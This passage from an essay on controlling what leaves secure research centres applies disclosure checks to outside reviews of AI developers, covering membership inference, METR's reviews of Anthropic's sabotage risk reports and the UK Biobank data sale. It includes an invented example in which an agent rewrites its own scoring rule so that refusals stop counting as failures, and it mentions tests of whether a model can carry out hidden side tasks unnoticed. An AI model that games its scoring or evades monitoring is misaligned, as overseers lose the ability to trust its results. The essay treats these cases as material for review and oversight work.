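Other rules separate disclosure risk less clearly from judgments about the research itself. Both countries check that results fit the approved project, so a sound and harmless finding can fail because it answers a different question. The FSRDCs also refuse large tables that the researcher didn't describe in her proposal. Anyone who wants an exception has to argue that her result matters, so its merit again affects the decision. The Census Bureau also tries to avoid even the perception of a disclosure, which could rule out more than a numerical test would.

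One FSRDC rule would make it harder for researchers to check the Bureau's own work. A researcher who recalculates a statistic that the Bureau already publishes must use the official figure, calculate hers from data with noise already added, or justify the difference to the Disclosure Review Board. The rule has a good purpose, since releasing an unprotected version could undo the protection on the official one. But a researcher who thought the official figure was wrong couldn't publish her own beside it without the board's approval.

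The Department for Education's general terms are also stricter than those for the linked justice records. Researchers need its consent to publish their analysis unless the project agreement already allows publication. The department had also promised not to use some exam results from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted schools, to hold schools to account. It therefore bars researchers from using them that way and from publishing those results for individual schools. A checker would have to refuse a school's average even if it covered 200 pupils and identified none of them.

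## What an output check would look for in AI research

Statistical disclosure control hides individual people and firms but lets general findings out. If the economist finds that firms become more productive when they spend more on research, the Census Bureau has no reason to withhold that finding if nobody can trace it to a particular firm. Bailie and Gong call a flow of information "statistical" when the sender intends it to describe a population, rather than the people or firms that supplied the data. The Five Safes framework assumes that every flow is statistical.

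An AI developer may want to hide a general finding. For example, it might discover that a model gives fewer false answers if training penalises confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. A rival could use that finding without seeing any individual records. Averaging makes the leak worse, because the result of one training run might be luck, while an average over 50 runs shows the rival that the method is reliable and worth copying.

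For the same reason, no minimum count can protect a training method. Adding random noise doesn't help much either. If the method cuts false answers by 50 per cent and the developer publishes a figure that could be ten points too high or too low, a rival still learns that the method works. Even differential privacy fails here, because it limits how much any one record can change a published result, and the effect of a good training method hardly depends on any one record.

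### Models that leave health-data centres

Secure research centres already face one kind of output that their staff can't check by reading it. Researchers use patients' records to train models that predict, for example, who will develop a disease, and then want to take the models away so that hospitals can use them. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) explains why the usual output check doesn't work on these models.

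A saved model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and may have millions of them. The file may also contain the researcher's settings and the names of variables. Some types of model keep records from the training data, because they make predictions by comparing new cases with old ones. A researcher could take patients' data out in such a file without realising it, or deliberately hide data there. A checker who scrolls through the numbers and sees nothing suspicious therefore has little evidence that the file is safe to release.

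A file that contains no patient records can still identify patients. In membership inference, an attacker who already has somebody's details works out whether that person was in a model's training data. The attack works because models often make more confident predictions about cases from their training data than about new ones. Suppose a model trained on the patients of an HIV clinic predicts how people will respond to a drug. It typically gives its predictions for new patients a probability of 70 per cent, but when the attacker enters one man's details, the figure is 98 per cent, so the attacker can guess that he attended the clinic. Attackers usually learn what level of confidence is suspicious by training imitation models, because they know exactly which records went into those.

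Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 British and six international centres. None of the centres had mature procedures or tools for checking models before release. They relied partly on manual checks, which the researchers thought were probably inadequate. Most checkers were likely to know little about machine learning.

Some of the same researchers then helped to build SACRO-ML, a companion to the SACRO tools for tables and regressions. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that SACRO-ML runs before and after training. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, and the standard software allows a group of one. The centre can set a higher minimum, much like the minimum count for a table, in a file that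 researchers can't edit.

Once a model has been trained, SACRO-ML attacks it. In the harshest membership test, it trains a second model to use the first model's predictions to distinguish records that were in the training data from records that were not. A real attacker would rarely have so much information, so a model that passes this test should be hard to attack in practice. Smith and colleagues also include a published attack that looks for the few people most at risk, because a model with a low average risk can still expose individual patients.

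Another test hides one value in a patient's record, tries every possible value in its place, and selects the one that makes the model most confident. Suppose this recovers smoking habits for 30 per cent of the training records and 20 per cent of the others. The ratio is 1.5, and SACRO-ML counts anything above 1 as a leak. At a ratio of 1, the model would reveal no more about the patients it was trained on than about anyone else.

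Smith and colleagues chose this measure because any useful model contains some general knowledge, which they don't count as a leak. But general knowledge is often what an AI developer most wants to protect, so a model could pass every test in SACRO-ML and still reveal the developer's best idea.

The software could help check one kind of output from a review, a trained model. Suppose the reviewer trains a small model to find transcripts in which an agent changed its scoring rule, and wants to publish it for other reviewers to use. The membership test could show whether someone could tell from her model which transcripts she trained it on. She would have to leave some transcripts out of the training for comparison. Jefferson and colleagues similarly suggest that the custodian of a large health dataset keep back 10 per cent of it for its own checks.

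### Five things to protect

Most reviewers will want to take out a written report rather than a model. The checker would need to look for at least five kinds of protected information in the report.

| Protected information | How a report could reveal it | Is a clear test possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the parameters of the developer's model) | An attached file, or a very large number of the model's answers | Yes: limit file types, file sizes and the number of answers |
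| Training methods | A setting, a recipe or a failed experiment | No: somebody has to judge what a rival would learn |
| Hazardous knowledge | Instructions for making a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack | Only in obvious cases |
| User data | Names or private details in a transcript | Mostly: apply the existing rules for personal data |
| Unpatched weaknesses | A prompt that gets around the safety controls | Yes: try it on the current model |

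Model weights are the easiest to protect because they take up far more space than a report. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, while a long report with charts takes up a few megabytes. A rival could also train an imitation on the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have done this by sending OpenAI's models large numbers of automated queries. A review that quotes 100 answers would give a rival too few to train an imitation.

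The old statistical rules still work for user data. The checker can remove names from quotations and apply a minimum count to a table showing how many customers asked about a medical condition.

The checker can test for an unpatched weakness by trying the trick that the report describes. If it still works, the checker should withhold the details until the developer has fixed the problem, but the report can mention that a weakness exists. The delay needs a limit, such as 90 days, or the developer could keep the weakness secret by never fixing it. The same trick may work on other companies' models, so the checker should try it on those too.

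A rule can ban obviously hazardous knowledge, such as working attack code. A passage that supplies one missing step in a dangerous process is harder to judge, because a specialist has to compare it with what is already public, and two specialists may disagree. A reviewer can usually leave the step out and write instead that the model gave instructions which a specialist judged to be correct.

Training methods are the hardest category, and probably the one that checkers would argue about most, because nobody can say how many details of a method are too many to release. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risk that somebody uses such details to build a similar model with the case of a former Google employee, whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing information about the hardware and software of Google's AI training centres. The public details of the case don't show whether anyone used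 the information to build a model, and this kind of uncertainty is typical.

A checker could ask whether a sentence in the report would let a competent engineer at a rival company skip an experiment. Answering that takes knowledge of what rivals have already discovered, and most people with that knowledge work for the developer or for a rival. The developer could make the job easier by listing the methods and settings it considers secret before the review starts. The checker would then mostly compare the report with the list. The reviewer should see the list too, so that she can object if it covers much of what she needs to check.

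### A six-sentence report

Suppose the reviewer has finished checking the developer's claim that its new training method halved false answers. The developer had also announced that the method made the model more reliable, and it had reported six training runs. The reviewer submits a six-sentence summary.

| | Draft sentence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Among the questions that the model answered, false answers fell from 21 to 14 per cent. | Release |
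| 2 | The improvement disappears if the penalty for a false answer is 0.1 instead of 0.3. | Release without the numbers or the name of the setting |
| 3 | After seeing the scores, the agent wrote: "Refusals are hurting us, so I'll stop counting them as failures." | Release |
| 4 | The experiment used 589,824 accelerator-hours. | Replace with a range |
| 5 | The team abandoned 18 training runs besides the six it reported. | Release |
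| 6 | The evidence does not support the claim that the model has become more reliable. | Release |

The effect size in the first sentence reveals little, since the developer has already announced that the method works. If the reviewer had found the same figure for a method the developer had never mentioned, the checker might have to withhold it, because rivals would learn from it which idea to try next.

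The second sentence contains a training setting, which belongs on the developer's list of secrets. She could instead write, "The improvement disappeared when the team tried another value for one training setting." Readers would still learn that the result is fragile. The exact values can go into a private version of the report, in case the developer disputes the finding.

The quotation doesn't name anyone or describe the training method. A paraphrase would be safer for the developer but worse for readers, because it would leave out the agent's stated reason for changing the rule. That reason may not be the true one, but readers can judge it better in the agent's own words.

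The fourth and fifth sentences look harmless when a checker reads them separately. Together with the six runs the developer has already reported, they reveal the amount of computing in an average run:

589,824 ÷ (6 + 18) = 24,576 accelerator-hours

A rival can also use this to estimate how much text the method needs, which the developer never disclosed. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose the developer has published that its model has 70 billion parameters, and each accelerator performs 400 trillion operations a second. One run then takes about 3.5 × 10²² operations, and dividing by six times 70 billion gives roughly 84 billion tokens. The estimate will be too low for a full run if the team stopped some of the abandoned runs early, but it still saves the rival some guesswork.

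The checker has to blur one of the two figures. Readers need the number of abandoned runs, because it shows how many chances the team had to get a lucky result. They need the total computing less, so the report could give it as a range, from 100,000 to 1 million accelerator-hours. The rival's estimate would then range from about 14 billion to 143 billion tokens. If the developer had claimed that its method needed little computing, the total would matter more and the checker might have to blur the number of runs instead.

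This is related to the differencing problem in statistical tables, and a checker can catch it only by keeping a list of everything already public, including the developer's own papers and any earlier reviews.

The last sentence contains no method, weakness or personal information. A rival learns from it only that a public claim is doubtful. The developer may strongly want to remove it, but none of the five categories justifies removing it.

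### Redactions in published reviews

Some developers have already let outsiders read material that they removed from their public reports. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude models might cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR compared the full text with the redacted version. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them affected METR's own disagreements with the report.

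Anthropic removed technical details about its training, its filtering of training data, its internal research and the differences between its models. It marked each cut where it occurred. METR found the cuts reasonable, but two of them hid information that mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up its training, and details of how two of the models differed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared privately. Readers couldn't see the estimate, but they knew that it existed and that METR had used it. METR had not been able to verify the estimate directly.

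Anthropic's next report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Footnotes gave the reason for each, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five, although it thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It also said that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety passage also concerned Anthropic's operational security. Only a reader of the redacted text could have noticed either point. Anthropic said in a document on the risks of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would again show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

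METR's own reviews were also checked, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic changed nothing in the 2025 review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about how the new model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's. The published version describes those differences only as "plausibly significant enough" to make the older model's good behaviour weak evidence about the new one. The Census Bureau also checks words such as "large" because they can reveal too much.

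The check left some unflattering material in. The same review disclosed, from private correspondence, that Anthropic's test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. METR said this slightly raised its expectation of finding uncaught problems in other experiments.

METR published a harsher verdict in May 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "under 50 per cent", which is compatible with a great deal of risk.

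Anthropic had also written that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, but still published its original review. The summary in METR (2026) says that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but made no redactions. This is a useful precedent for the sixth sentence in the example, but it isn't a very demanding test. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, so Anthropic had less reason to use its veto than if METR had called the model dangerous.

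Comments on redactions also cover only text that a developer wrote and then removed, and readers can at least see from a black bar that such text is missing. The May review found no specific redactions to comment on, even though Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In 2025, METR published a checklist of assumptions that it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but could not publish the answers.

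For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave companies some control over the facts it published but kept control of its conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company could redact or anonymise its own information, but none had the right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small changes in response. METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report noted.

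METR acknowledged weaknesses in this arrangement. A company could leave at any point before approving its information, and METR would not tell the public. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and it was slow to challenge them because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor particularly relevant. Leaving out such claims is reasonable, but readers have to trust that METR would also have left out flattering claims that were equally weak.

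### Rules for the checker

The developer and the reviewer should agree on the grounds for withholding text before the reviewer sees any results. They could start with the five categories above. A ground such as "commercially sensitive" is too broad, because it would cover an unfavourable review. If the developer wants to protect customers' names, prices or launch dates, the agreement can list them.

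The checker would give a written reason for each cut. Anthropic's footnotes are a good model, but they should also describe what is missing, such as "the value of a training setting". The reviewer, who has read the full text, would then say whether she accepts the reason and whether the missing words affect her conclusion. If she and the checker disagree, the published report should include both views.

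A time limit would stop a developer from delaying an awkward report until nobody cared about it. METR sent its final Opus 4.6 review to Anthropic for checking on 4 March, and METR (2026) announced it on 12 March. A company can therefore check a 23-page review in about a week, so a limit of ten working days would be generous. The clock could pause while the reviewer answered a question, but it shouldn't restart from zero, as it did under the ONS rule. If the checker missed the deadline, the report would come out, except for any passages with a pending question about hazardous knowledge, user data or an unpatched weakness. A missed deadline shouldn't release those passages, because they could harm people outside the company.

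The verdict should not have to wait for any of this. The reviewer could choose from four verdicts agreed in advance: "supported", "partly supported", "unsupported" and "impossible to tell". That choice carries very little information and can't contain a training setting or a dangerous instruction. The Census Bureau has a faster review for researchers who report only whether an effect is positive and significant, and a verdict from a fixed list is even safer to release.

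A bare verdict can be unfair to a developer, because readers can't see how serious the fault was. The developer could publish a reply on the same day, and would have a reason to release the full report quickly if it thought the details would help its case. The rule should apply only to claims that the developer has already made in public. If the developer has kept a method secret, its rivals would learn from even the word "supported" that the method works.

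## How the five controls combine, and how well they have held

Every control described so far leaves a gap for another to cover. Vetting can't rule out a dishonest researcher, so the centre stops her from copying files. She can still take results away, so someone checks those too. A custodian can't tell whether the controls are enough by scoring each one and adding up the scores, because the effect of one control depends on the others.

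### Why the scores can't be added

Suppose a centre is considering a stricter login that locks the screen after two minutes. Trained researchers put up with it. Untrained researchers get annoyed and start sharing one account that somebody keeps open all day. With invented numbers, the security failures per 1,000 sessions might be:

| | Old login | Stricter login |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained researchers | 20 | 25 |
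| Trained researchers | 10 | 2 |

The stricter login prevents 8 failures among trained researchers but adds 5 among untrained ones, so a fixed number of points would not describe its value. The same is true of training, which prevents 10 failures with the old login and 23 with the stricter one.

Green and Ritchie put the problem in symbols, using only two of the controls to keep it short. Adding up scores assumes that a formula *f* can combine two separate quantities:

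safe use = *f*(people, setting)

They argue that the real relationship is closer to this, where the vertical bar means "given":

safe use = *f*(people | setting, setting | people)

In the example, the custodian has to judge the researchers and their login together, because whether one is adequate depends on the other. Different specialists can still work on each control separately at first. A software designer can assume that users will be trained, as long as somebody later checks that this is true of the finished system.

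Green and Ritchie have other reasons for refusing a common measure. A project might save lives, or it might lead to a breach that nobody can foresee, and neither can be given a usable number. The risk that someone identifies a person in the data, which some people would use as the measure, doesn't settle whether to go ahead, because a custodian can almost always reduce it by spending more on one control or another. Moving from a licensed download to a secure centre also changes the kind of risk as well as the amount.

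Statisticians have software that calculates disclosure risk to many decimal places, but its users must first guess how much an attacker knows, how long the attacker will keep trying and what other statistics will come out later. People also change their behaviour in response to the system around them, as the untrained researchers did with the login. Readers tend to trust a number more than a description, whether or not it is accurate. Green and Ritchie therefore count the lack of a measure as a strength, because custodians then have to discuss the evidence.

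This is a convincing argument against a total score, but a custodian should still count each kind of failure. A centre can count shared logins, files researchers failed to delete and leaks its checkers missed without converting them all to one unit.

### The case against the framework

The best-known attack on the Five Safes came while Australia was preparing to put the framework into federal law. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, argued that it was unsuitable for deciding what data to release. Their case rests on four premises:

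- It has no standard of safety. A custodian could make people perfectly "safe" by admitting nobody, and data perfectly "safe" by deleting them. Any useful system falls short of that, and the framework doesn't say how far short is acceptable.
- It has no preference for strong technical protection. Differential privacy and cryptography can offer guarantees that a signed promise can't, but a custodian can choose the promise and still claim to follow the framework.
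- It judges risk at one moment. A trustworthy researcher's motives can change, and a newly published dataset can make old records identifiable. Cryptographers, by contrast, rate a key as secure against a certain kind of attacker until a certain date.
- It assumes that sharing serves the public. Governments adopt the framework because they want to make more use of data, which may not be what the people in the data want. Australian privacy law already allowed sharing with consent or for a recognised public interest.

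Culnane and colleagues also reject the idea that strength in one control can make up for weakness in another. Supporters had compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which a sound engineer turns some frequencies up and others down. Culnane and colleagues compare it to a house of cards. If the custodian misjudges a researcher, it will also misjudge her project, because she wrote the project description. Similarly, a remote desktop protects the data only if she doesn't record her screen.

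Green and Ritchie reply that this argument treats "safe" as an absolute standard, which the framework doesn't claim to meet. In their view, the controls are "scales, not targets", so showing that perfect safety is impossible doesn't refute them. That answers part of the first premise, but it doesn't explain how a custodian can tell when a combination of controls is good enough, and they don't claim that the framework can do this. They mention a British government organisation that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they describe as meaningless.

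Bailie and Gong take a middle position. They separate the theory, which says that five things together determine the risk of disclosure, from the guidelines that custodians use to set each one. They argue that most critics attack the guidelines rather than the theory. They concede that the framework provides no benchmarks or guarantees. They suggest using it to ask whether each flow of information is appropriate by the standards of the people affected, which avoids calculating a total risk. This is a fair defence of the theory, but custodians still need the guidelines to decide whether to give someone access.

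The second premise holds in a narrower form. Mathematics can't replace every judgement because, as Bailie and Gong point out, differential privacy covers only some aspects of data and outputs. But a contract is a poor substitute where a technical barrier would work, and the framework contains no such guidance for custodians.

The third and fourth premises fit the framework better than British practice. Accreditations of secure centres expire, and assessors review the centres between accreditations. The Digital Economy Act also makes public interest a condition of approval. An organisation that adopted the Five Safes without such a law would have neither protection.

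The two sides disagree less about dependence than they seem to, because Green and Ritchie also say that each control relies on the others. Bailie and Gong disagree, calling the controls "related yet independent". The house of cards comparison overstates the dependence, though. Culnane and colleagues themselves accept that a determined attacker in a physically secure centre can take little more than she can remember. That setting still limits the damage after vetting has failed because it doesn't depend on her good behaviour, whereas a remote desktop without an output check depends on it heavily.

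### The sale of UK Biobank's data

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, says it follows the Five Safes. In April 2026, it had some form of control for each of the five. It removed identifiers, approved projects, vetted researchers, bound their institutions by contract and reviewed their publications. On 14 April, an anonymous researcher emailed to say that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace.

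UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's account in June. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, including one that described data on all 500,000 people. In two cases, the hospital involved said someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's login. The third remains unexplained. UK Biobank believes nobody bought data through the listings, but it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it had little chance to verify.

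Since 2024, most researchers had worked on UK Biobank's own platform, which blocked downloads of the original data files but let them download their results. No check established whether a "results" file contained participants' records, so someone could take records out without hacking anything. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data and exported it as results.

The thieves bypassed the vetting with borrowed logins, and the rest of the protection relied on users obeying the rules. Culnane and colleagues had predicted something close to this. An output check could have caught the files no matter whose login the thieves used. In the SRS, ONS checks outputs and approves where people work, so the same theft would have been much harder there.

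UK Biobank had been developing an automated check, due in early 2027, because it estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff. When it closed the platform, it had to notify over 28,000 researchers. A developer that hosts a few dozen outside reviews a year couldn't claim the same difficulty.

The consequences came quickly:

- UK Biobank banned four Chinese hospitals. It may reconsider two of them, because the dataset that one of the pair examined had come from a different project.
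- It closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, which ended analyses that were still running. Researchers complained of missed thesis and conference deadlines.
- The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, made enquiries, including one into whether a third party had committed a crime.
- By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about 1 in 2,700 of those whom UK Biobank could contact.

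UK Biobank had a crisis plan, and staff began investigating within hours. But the full board heard about the problem a week after the tip-off, and many participants learned of it from the news. The Australian Computer Society had proposed extending the Five Safes with "safe response", meaning a plan for accidents. Green and Ritchie thought the existing five could cover this, though they acknowledged that a separate heading might force organisations to address it.

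UK Biobank can't get all its data back. Before 2024, it let around 1,500 institutions download records, and about 700 of them have failed to confirm that they deleted theirs. Approved researchers have also put records online by mistake. Journals often require them to publish their code, and some uploaded data with it to GitHub, a code-sharing website. The Next Web reported that an investigation in March found dozens of such leaks. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* notes that nobody has shown widespread re-identification as a result.

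UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which anyone identified a participant without that participant's help. Its committee still wants new research on the risk of identification, partly because of recent AI models. That supports the third premise of *Not fit for Purpose*, that records that were hard to identify when a researcher downloaded them in 2012 may be easier to identify now, and the custodian can't add protection to a copy it no longer controls.

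### How much a quiet record proves

The independent risk expert who advised UK Biobank concluded that it might never have learned of the sale without the emailed tip-off. None of its controls for detecting exposed data had raised an alarm. A service that reports no breaches may therefore have had some without knowing.

People who run secure services have long accepted that some incidents will happen. The breach policy of an earlier British research network, ADRN (2015), said that a breach might occur despite every safeguard, and that remote access requires some trust because staff can't supervise users directly.

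In 2023, assessors rated the security of the SRS as "capable" overall, with nine areas of control "mature" and six "capable", according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 7 December 2023* (2024). The panel let the SRS keep its accreditation. These ratings describe the controls and don't measure how often researchers broke the rules. The panel also noted a lack of management information across the centres under review and asked for more attention to it.

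One year without a known failure proves little. Suppose a service the size of the SRS, with 868 projects, had such a year. Even if it detected every failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 290 projects a year, because at that rate there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. If it detected only one failure in ten, the rate could be as high as 1 in 29. Ten such years in a row would reduce both limits tenfold, provided that the service and its users stayed much the same.

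### Services that close or change course

A secure centre can also fail by being unavailable. ONS planned to move SRS users to a newer platform, the Integrated Data Service (IDS). It explained in *Introducing the replacement to the Research Accreditation Service (RAS)* that it had postponed the move pending further reviews of whether IDS was ready for them.

The SRS and the IDS both used an accreditation system run by a contractor whose contract was due to end in spring 2025. ONS expected to run the two services side by side for longer, so it designed two replacement systems, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics introduces replacement for the Research Accreditation Service* (2025). Six months later, ONS dropped the move from the SRS to the IDS. It would run the SRS indefinitely, and the IDS would take no new applications for external research.

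ONS gave no reasons in its notice to users. It told people with projects in the IDS that it hoped to explain their position within a few weeks. ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) records that the IDS website had closed by 3 October. ONS and its users lost time, but the SRS was still available to researchers because ONS had not shut it down in advance.

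The American network has nearly doubled in size since 2015, and the Census Bureau now quotes a shorter wait for output checks. Neither change shows whether staffing kept pace, or how reliably the centres operated in 2025 and 2026. Cornell University's server for synthetic survey data, a smaller American service, closed nearly two years before the Bureau announced the current download system.

An interruption would be more awkward in a review of an AI developer, because the developer might benefit from it. After a security incident, the developer could suspend the review for months, whether or not it had good reason to. The agreement could extend the reviewer's deadline by the length of the suspension and let her say publicly that the developer had suspended her access.

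### Failures that nobody can reverse

Statistical agencies accept a small risk of failure so that useful research can be done. If 1 project in 1,000 has a failure each year, 868 projects would be expected to produce about 0.9 failures a year, with about a 58 per cent chance of at least one in a year. The rate is an assumption, but it is needed here only to compare risks, and Green and Ritchie accept that numbers can help with that.

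Suppose the typical failure is a table that reveals the turnover of two firms. This harms the firms, and ONS can't undo the disclosure if a competitor has already read the table. But it can withdraw the table, warn the firms and retrain the researcher, and other firms' records remain confidential. A service that had one such failure a year could reasonably continue.

If a failure released the weights of an advanced AI model, anyone with suitable computers could run the model, and the developer couldn't withdraw it, as Meta found with LLaMA. Stolen health records can't be recalled either, but whoever has them must work out whose they are before exposing anyone, while stolen weights can be used without that step. An average of 0.9 failures a year therefore doesn't show what rate a developer should accept, because one release of weights could do more damage than centuries of disclosive tables.

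Suppose outsiders carry out 50 reviews of AI research a year, with the same failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per review. If every reviewer received a copy of the weights, the chance of at least one release over ten years would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

If only two reviews a year needed a copy of the weights, there would be 20 in the decade, and the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. Weights are worth stealing, so thieves might try harder for them than for survey records. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance over 20 reviews would be about 18 per cent. Keeping weights out of most reviews helps a great deal but doesn't make the remaining ones safe.

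Most of the checks in the earlier examples don't require the reviewer to hold the weights:

| Review task | What the reviewer handles | Worst likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored answers | Answers and a scoring program | Private test questions |
| Find out who changed a scoring rule | Edit history, agents' logs and messages | Training methods or personal data |
| Count suspicious runs | Totals from a script that the custodian runs | Very little |
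| Try new questions on the model | Answers sent from the developer's machines | A way around the safety controls |
| Confirm that two models are identical | A digital fingerprint of each file | Almost nothing |
| Repeat the training elsewhere | A working copy of the model | The weights |

Some smaller losses, such as a leaked training method, are also permanent. These tasks still need a secure setting and an output check, but a failure would usually expose part of one experiment rather than the whole model.

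Repeating the training is the main exception. The reviewer could often leave the weights where they are, specify the runs she wants and receive only the scores. Her review would then add little to the risk of theft, because the developer already keeps the model there and its staff use it every day. But she would have to rely more on the developer to carry out the runs honestly.

The five controls don't work if the reviewer's computer can reach the weights through a forgotten connection. UK Biobank's rules prohibited people from taking out participants' records, but its software let them do it. Before each review, the developer could hire security testers to sit at the reviewer's desk, use her login and try to copy the weights.

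## Checking finished research inside a secure centre

Suppose the economist publishes a paper showing that firms become more productive when they spend more on research. Her data never left the secure centre, so a referee who doubts the result can't rerun her program without getting a project approved and waiting months. Many journals can only ask her to explain in a public file how others could apply for the data, according to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *Reproducibility and confidential or proprietary data*.

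The centre itself still has the records, and usually the program too. In France, an outside body goes in and reruns the work.

### Certificates from a French centre

CASD is France's secure research centre for confidential government data. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) describes an arrangement in which a trusted third party, cascad (the Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data), certifies that results from such data can be reproduced. Cascad is a non-profit whose funders include the national research agency CNRS and the business school HEC Paris, according to CASD's *call for projects*.

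CASD and cascad's founders, who wrote about the scheme in Times Higher Education's *Data police force will help clean up research*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The author asks for a certificate and supplies her code.
2. The authority that controls access to the data gives permission. This is often the French committee on statistical confidentiality.
3. A cascad reviewer runs the code on the confidential data, in a different secure environment from the one the author used.
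4. The reviewer compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper. If they match, the author can send the certificate to a journal with her manuscript.

CASD uses a separate environment for security. The separation probably also makes the test stricter, because the code can't use a file the author left in her own workspace and forgot about.

A rerun can fail for ordinary reasons. The author may have updated a software package, deleted an intermediate file or corrected one number by hand in the final table. A mismatch shows only that the code and the paper differ, so the reviewer has to find out why before drawing conclusions about the finding.

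CASD counts more than 30 certifications since the pilot. The success rate can't be calculated from this count alone, and it would be hard to interpret anyway, because authors who volunteer for a check are probably the ones whose code works.

The American Economic Association's data editor checks the code behind papers in its journals. When the data are restricted, the editor needs help from someone with access, and has worked with cascad to check papers that use French administrative records. The Labor Dynamics Institute raises two other possibilities: the author could lend her data to the journal for the check, or a network of insiders who already have access could run her code. An AI developer's only insiders are its own staff, so under the second option the company would be checking itself. The French arrangement suits a developer better because an outsider comes to the records, which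 stay where they are.

The Bank of Portugal reruns outside researchers' code as part of ordinary access, much as the Census Bureau does with its validation server. Researchers write their scripts using records that the bank has deliberately altered, and staff then run the scripts on the originals, according to *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023). Researchers therefore find out before publication whether their code works when someone else runs it.

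### What a researcher leaves behind

These checks are only possible if the files still exist, so the Census Bureau requires researchers at its data centres to document every result they publish. The economist has to supply the program, its output and any log the software produced. She also has to trace her data from the files the Bureau first gave her to the ones used for her final tables, naming each program and file in between. A staff member reads her technical report to see whether another researcher could follow it.

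The Bureau normally keeps a finished project on its servers for two years and then moves it to tape, from which staff can restore it. If the economist reopens it to answer a journal's referees, she can't use new data or new samples.

A developer could copy most of these rules, but it would also have to keep the saved models, the prompts, the edit history and the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training data). Limited storage is a weak reason to delete any of these. If each saved version of a model takes up 200 gigabytes, 40 versions take up 8 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

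### Four ways to check a result

*The role of third-party verification in research reproducibility* (Pérignon, 2023) defines reproducibility as getting similar results from the same data and code. A reviewer can go further and change the analysis, the experiment or the whole approach.

| Check | What the reviewer needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same records | The code, the stored records and matching software | Missing files, copying mistakes, figures that the code doesn't produce | A misleading measure, a lucky result |
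| Reanalyse the records | The full records, including unreported runs, and freedom to write new code | Bugs, misleading measures, selective reporting | Faults in how the records came about |
| Repeat the experiment with new seeds or models | Training code, models and accelerators | Lucky runs, effects that appear in only one model | A faulty test that every run shares |
| Test the claim by another method | Sometimes only the ability to question the model | A measure that doesn't capture what the claim says | The exact place where the original went wrong |

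A reviewer could rerun the economist's program. He could also reanalyse her data, for example by counting software purchases as research spending and checking whether the effect is still there. The same firms can't go through the same years again, but he could repeat the study on another country's firms. Or he could use a different method, such as comparing firms just above and just below the cut-off for a research tax credit.

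The reviewer could run the same four checks on the developer's claim about false answers: rerun the scoring program, count refusals as failures, retrain the model with new seeds, or have people question the model in long conversations and check what it tells them. Unlike the economist, the developer can repeat its experiment as often as it can afford to.

### The best of 40 attempts

Suppose an AI agent tries 40 versions of a new training method, each with a different seed, and writes up the best one. The method has no effect, but the developer reports that it cut false answers from 20 to 15.7 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions.

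Scores vary from seed to seed even when the method has no effect. Suppose they follow a bell curve around 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 40 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations from the middle:

20 − (2.16 × 2) ≈ 15.7 per cent

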